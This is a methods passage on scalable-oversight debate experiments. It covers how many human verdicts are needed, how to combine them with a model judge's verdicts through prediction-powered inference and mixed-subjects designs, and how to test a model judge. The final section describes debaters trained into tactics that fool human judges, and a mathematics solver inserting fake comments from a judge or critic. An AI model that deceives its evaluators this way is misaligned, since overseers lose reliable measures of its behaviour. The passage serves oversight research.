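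Asking the same ten people for more verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.05, their verdicts can never provide more information than 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent ones. According to guidance from the University of Geneva (2026), repeated measurements add little when one person's results are highly correlated.

A better solution is to have every judge work under both protocols, on different questions. A good judge raises the accuracy of both, so the advantage cancels out when the team subtracts one from the other. In the example, about 20 judges giving 29 verdicts each would be enough, instead of 48. The University of Geneva gives similar figures for detecting a medium-sized difference between two averages, with 34 people needed in a paired design and 128 in separate groups. The saving is smaller if debate helps some judges much more than others.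 Judges also improve with practice, so half of them should start with each protocol.

Verdicts on the same question are correlated too, because some questions are hard for everyone. The team therefore learns more from 290 verdicts spread over 290 questions than from 290 verdicts on 47 questions, the number Khan and colleagues used. The team can also use the same questions under both protocols, with different people judging each version, so that neither protocol gets easier questions.

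### Combining a few human verdicts with many model verdicts

The team could save money by treating the model's verdicts as human verdicts, but this is risky even when the model usually predicts what people will do correctly. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The bias arises when the model's errors are related to what is being studied, as they are in the table above.

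Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to measure and remove this bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction on many items and correct it by the average error on a few. For a debate experiment, this becomes

estimated human accuracy = model's accuracy on all *N* debates + (people's accuracy − model's accuracy) on the *n* debates that both judged

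Suppose the model judges 5,000 debates and is right in 71% of them. People then judge a random 200 of these and are right in 80%, while the model is right in 70% of the same 200. Adding this 10-point difference to the model's 71% gives an estimate of 81% for people's accuracy on all 5,000. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because we can estimate the gap between its accuracy and people's from the human sample.

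To calculate the margin of error, count each right verdict as 1 and each wrong one as 0. The variance of the estimate is then

Var(model − human) / *n* + Var(model) / *N*

With thousands of model verdicts, the second term is tiny. The first is small only if people and the model tend to be right about the same debates. With the pattern of agreement in the table, Var(model − human) is 0.142, only slightly below the 0.16 for people's verdicts alone. Adding the 5,000 model verdicts to the 200 human ones therefore gives an estimate only about as precise as 213 human verdicts would give on their own. If the model matched people's verdicts less closely, adding its verdicts in this way could make the estimate less precise.

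Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem with a weight λ that depends on how informative the model is:

estimate = people's accuracy on the *n* debates + λ × (model's accuracy on all *N* − model's accuracy on the *n*)

If λ is 0, the estimate ignores the model, and if λ is 1, it is the same as in the original method. The variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(human, model) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(model)]

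In the example, λ is about 0.52. The model was right in 70% of the sampled debates and 71% of all debates, so the sample was probably slightly harder than average. The method therefore raises the estimate of human accuracy from 80% to about 80.5%. With the 200 human verdicts, the estimate is now about as precise as one from 316 human verdicts alone. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than one from the same human verdicts alone.

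The general formula for what the human verdicts are worth is

effective number = *n* / [1 − *r*² × *N* / (*N* + *n*)]

where *r* is the correlation between people's being right and the model's being right. The table gives the values for a very large number of model verdicts. The last column assumes that the correlation is the same under both protocols.

| Correlation | What 200 human verdicts are worth | Human verdicts per protocol to tell 80% from 70% |
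|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 290 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 278 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 218 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 148 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 55 |

If model verdicts correlate only weakly with human verdicts, they do little to reduce the number of human verdicts needed, because the formula squares the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, the model accounts for only 4% of the variance in people's verdicts, and collecting more model verdicts would not change that.

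In the debates about COVID-19, for example, the accuracies of people and GPT-4o and their rate of agreement imply a correlation of about 0.24. With that correlation, adding GPT-4o's verdicts to 200 human verdicts would give about the same precision as 212 human verdicts alone. In consultancy, where the two agreed less often, GPT-4o's verdicts would probably have helped even less.

A better model might raise the correlation, but only up to a limit, because no model can reliably predict one person's verdict when people often disagree about the same debate. *Validating language models as study participants* calls this limit a noise ceiling and notes that it is low in fields such as psychology.

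### Mixed-subjects designs

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, turn prediction-powered inference into a method for planning experiments. They treat human subjects as the gold standard and the model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". A power analysis then shows how to divide a budget between human subjects and the cheaper predictions.

In practice, the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above. In another study of two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains on tasks such as labelling texts, where people agree more. Judging a debate about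 a story, with quotations that anyone can check, may be closer to labelling a text than to deciding a moral dilemma, but none of these studies involved debate judges.

The method also works for a difference between two conditions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives several unbiased estimates of such a difference. One allows a separate λ for each condition, which is useful when a model judge predicts people's verdicts better in debate than in consultancy. Another uses two predictions for every item, one under each condition. A model, unlike a person, can judge the same question in a debate and then in a consultancy without remembering the debate. Subtracting one verdict from the other removes much of the effect of the question's difficulty.

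The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* works through a simulated example with a $5,000 budget, where each human response costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The best plan is to pay 970 people and make two predictions for each of 7,500 further cases. This would be as precise as an experiment with about 1,900 people and no predictions. However, the simulated predictions had correlations of about 0.77 and 0.64 with the outcomes, much higher than the 0.24 for the COVID-19 debates.

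Hullman and colleagues object that estimating the model's bias reliably takes a fair amount of human data, which may then answer the researchers' question without the model. For a team with 290 human verdicts per protocol and a correlation of 0.24, the objection seems right, since the model would save only about 16 of those verdicts. The model is more useful if the correlation is high or each human verdict takes 20 minutes of paid research.

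Other methods correct for the model's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) with its true and false positive rates. In the debates in the first table, the model is right on 85% of the questions that people get right and wrong on 85% of those they get wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore

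(0.71 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.80

which is people's true accuracy. But if the team used the same error rates for consultancy, it would get (0.77 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 89%, when people are right only 70% of the time. The team therefore needs human verdicts under every protocol it compares.

A mixed-subjects design lets researchers draw conclusions about human judges, with a valid margin of error, for the kinds of people and debates they sampled. It doesn't justify using the model alone in later experiments. The human verdicts used to correct the model's must also be ones it wasn't trained on, because its errors on its training examples will be unusually small.

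### What does the alternative annotator test permit?

Some researchers want to know whether they can replace people altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. For debate verdicts, it would work as follows:

1. Leave out one person, and compare that person's verdict on each debate with those of the others. Do the same for the model's verdict.
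2. Calculate the share of debates on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because human verdicts cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model wins against this person if its share is still significantly higher.
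4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method, but no model passed on all ten.

Passing the test justifies using the model instead of recruiting another person from the same group for the same task. It doesn't show that the model ranks protocols as people do. Because of the test's margin, a model can pass even if it matches people somewhat less well than another person would, and its extra mistakes might all fall under one protocol.

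The test also favors a model that matches the group's verdict over one that judges like an individual. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the best possible model always predicts the majority verdict. But groups can be more accurate than their members, as they were in Khan and colleagues' debates. In those debates, a model that always gave the group's verdict could pass easily and still overstate a single overseer's accuracy by at least 7 points.

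A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), drops the requirement that the same people judge every item, which few debate experiments could meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares how well the labels agree before and after the replacement. By default, the model passes if the test shows that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35.3% of model-dataset pairs passed with step-by-step prompting, and 47.3% passed with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

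No model passed on the persuasion dataset. Agreement among people was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and replacing one person with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. This is worrying for anyone who wants models to judge debates in place of people, though rating persuasive texts is a different task from deciding which answer is right.

Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version, in which a model fails if it makes the panel agree much more than people do. This version suits oversight experiments better, because a judge that is more consistent than people will not reproduce some of their mistakes.

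They recommend the test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2. If people make mistakes independently on two-option questions, with each option right half the time, their agreement on this scale is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is their accuracy, so they would need to be right about 72% of the time to reach 0.2. People often make the same mistakes, which raises agreement, but the test may still be unsuitable for the protocols that people find hardest.

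### A procedure for checking a model judge

1. **Preregister the comparison.** Before collecting human verdicts, write down the two protocols, the smallest difference that matters, the analysis and the exact set-up of the model judge. Cummins (2025) tried 252 configurations of simulated survey respondents and found that their match with human data varied substantially. A team that chooses its prompt after seeing the human verdicts could find a good match by luck. It should also not remove an apparent bias from the judge without checking whether people share it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of summaries to which people gave higher scores when they were longer. Correcting the judge for length there made it worse at picking out the best ones.

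2. **Run a pilot.** About 100 debates that both people and the model judge will give a rough estimate of the correlation between them. If it is below about 0.3, the team can expect the model's verdicts to add less than 10% to the value of the human ones, and may prefer to spend the whole budget on people. The judges should resemble the future overseers, since the result applies only to people like them.

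3. **Sample debates at random, with extra weight on disagreements.** The team can't know in advance where people will disagree with the model, but it can find debates on which two model judges disagree. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 debates, and people judge 60 of these and 140 of the other 800. If people are right in 60% of the first group and 90% of the second, the raw average is 81%. But the sample contains too many hard debates, so the team has to weight each group by its true size: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%. The 200 verdicts are then worth about 235 from a simple random sample. Taking 100 from each group would lose this benefit, because the larger group would have too few verdicts. The team must know each debate's chance of selection, so it can't just pick the ones that look interesting.

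4. **Include the strongest debaters available.** The sample should contain debates by several versions of the debaters, with enough by the strongest to analyse separately. Otherwise, a large number of easy debates by weak debaters could hide a problem with the strong ones.

5. **Report people's lead with its margin of error.** The team should give the result from the human verdicts alone next to the one that also uses the model's. If the leads of people and the model do not differ significantly, that isn't enough to show that they are the same, because a small sample would miss most differences. The team can say that the human data confirm the ranking if the whole confidence interval for people's lead is above zero.

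6. **Repeat the check when the debaters or the judge change.** A new prompt can be enough to change a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that a judge accepted too many answers when its prompt contained too many examples of accepted ones, and recommends checking against people on each new kind of data.

### Why the check does not cover stronger debaters

The correction in prediction-powered inference is valid only if the debates that people judged come from the same distribution as the rest. A random sample of today's debates meets this condition for today's debates, but not for debates by a stronger system, which may use arguments that the human judges never saw.

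Suppose the team finds that people judge debates with 80% accuracy and the model with 71%, a difference of 9 points. A developer then trains the debaters further, and they learn a tactic that fools people but not the model. People's accuracy falls to 65%, while the model's stays at 71%. If the team adds the old 9-point correction to the model's new accuracy, it will still estimate people's accuracy at 80%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Collecting more model verdicts would shrink that margin slightly but would not bring the estimate closer to 65%.

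Reweighting can help if the new debates are a different mix of familiar kinds, for example with more science questions and fewer stories, but not if they contain a tactic that appears in none of the debates people judged, because there are no examples to give more weight to. A random sample of 100 debates has a 37% chance of missing a tactic that appears in 1% of today's debates, and further training could then make that tactic common.

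The team can look for early signs that the correction no longer holds by comparing the accuracy of people and the model at several levels of debater strength. If the gap changes from 9 to 4 to −2 points as the debaters improve, the correction is already out of date. A steady gap is more reassuring, but it justifies at most a cautious guess about slightly stronger debaters, since new tactics can spread quickly. For example, a team that had checked Google DeepMind's mathematics solver only at the start of its training would have had no human verdicts on solutions with fake comments from a judge or critic.
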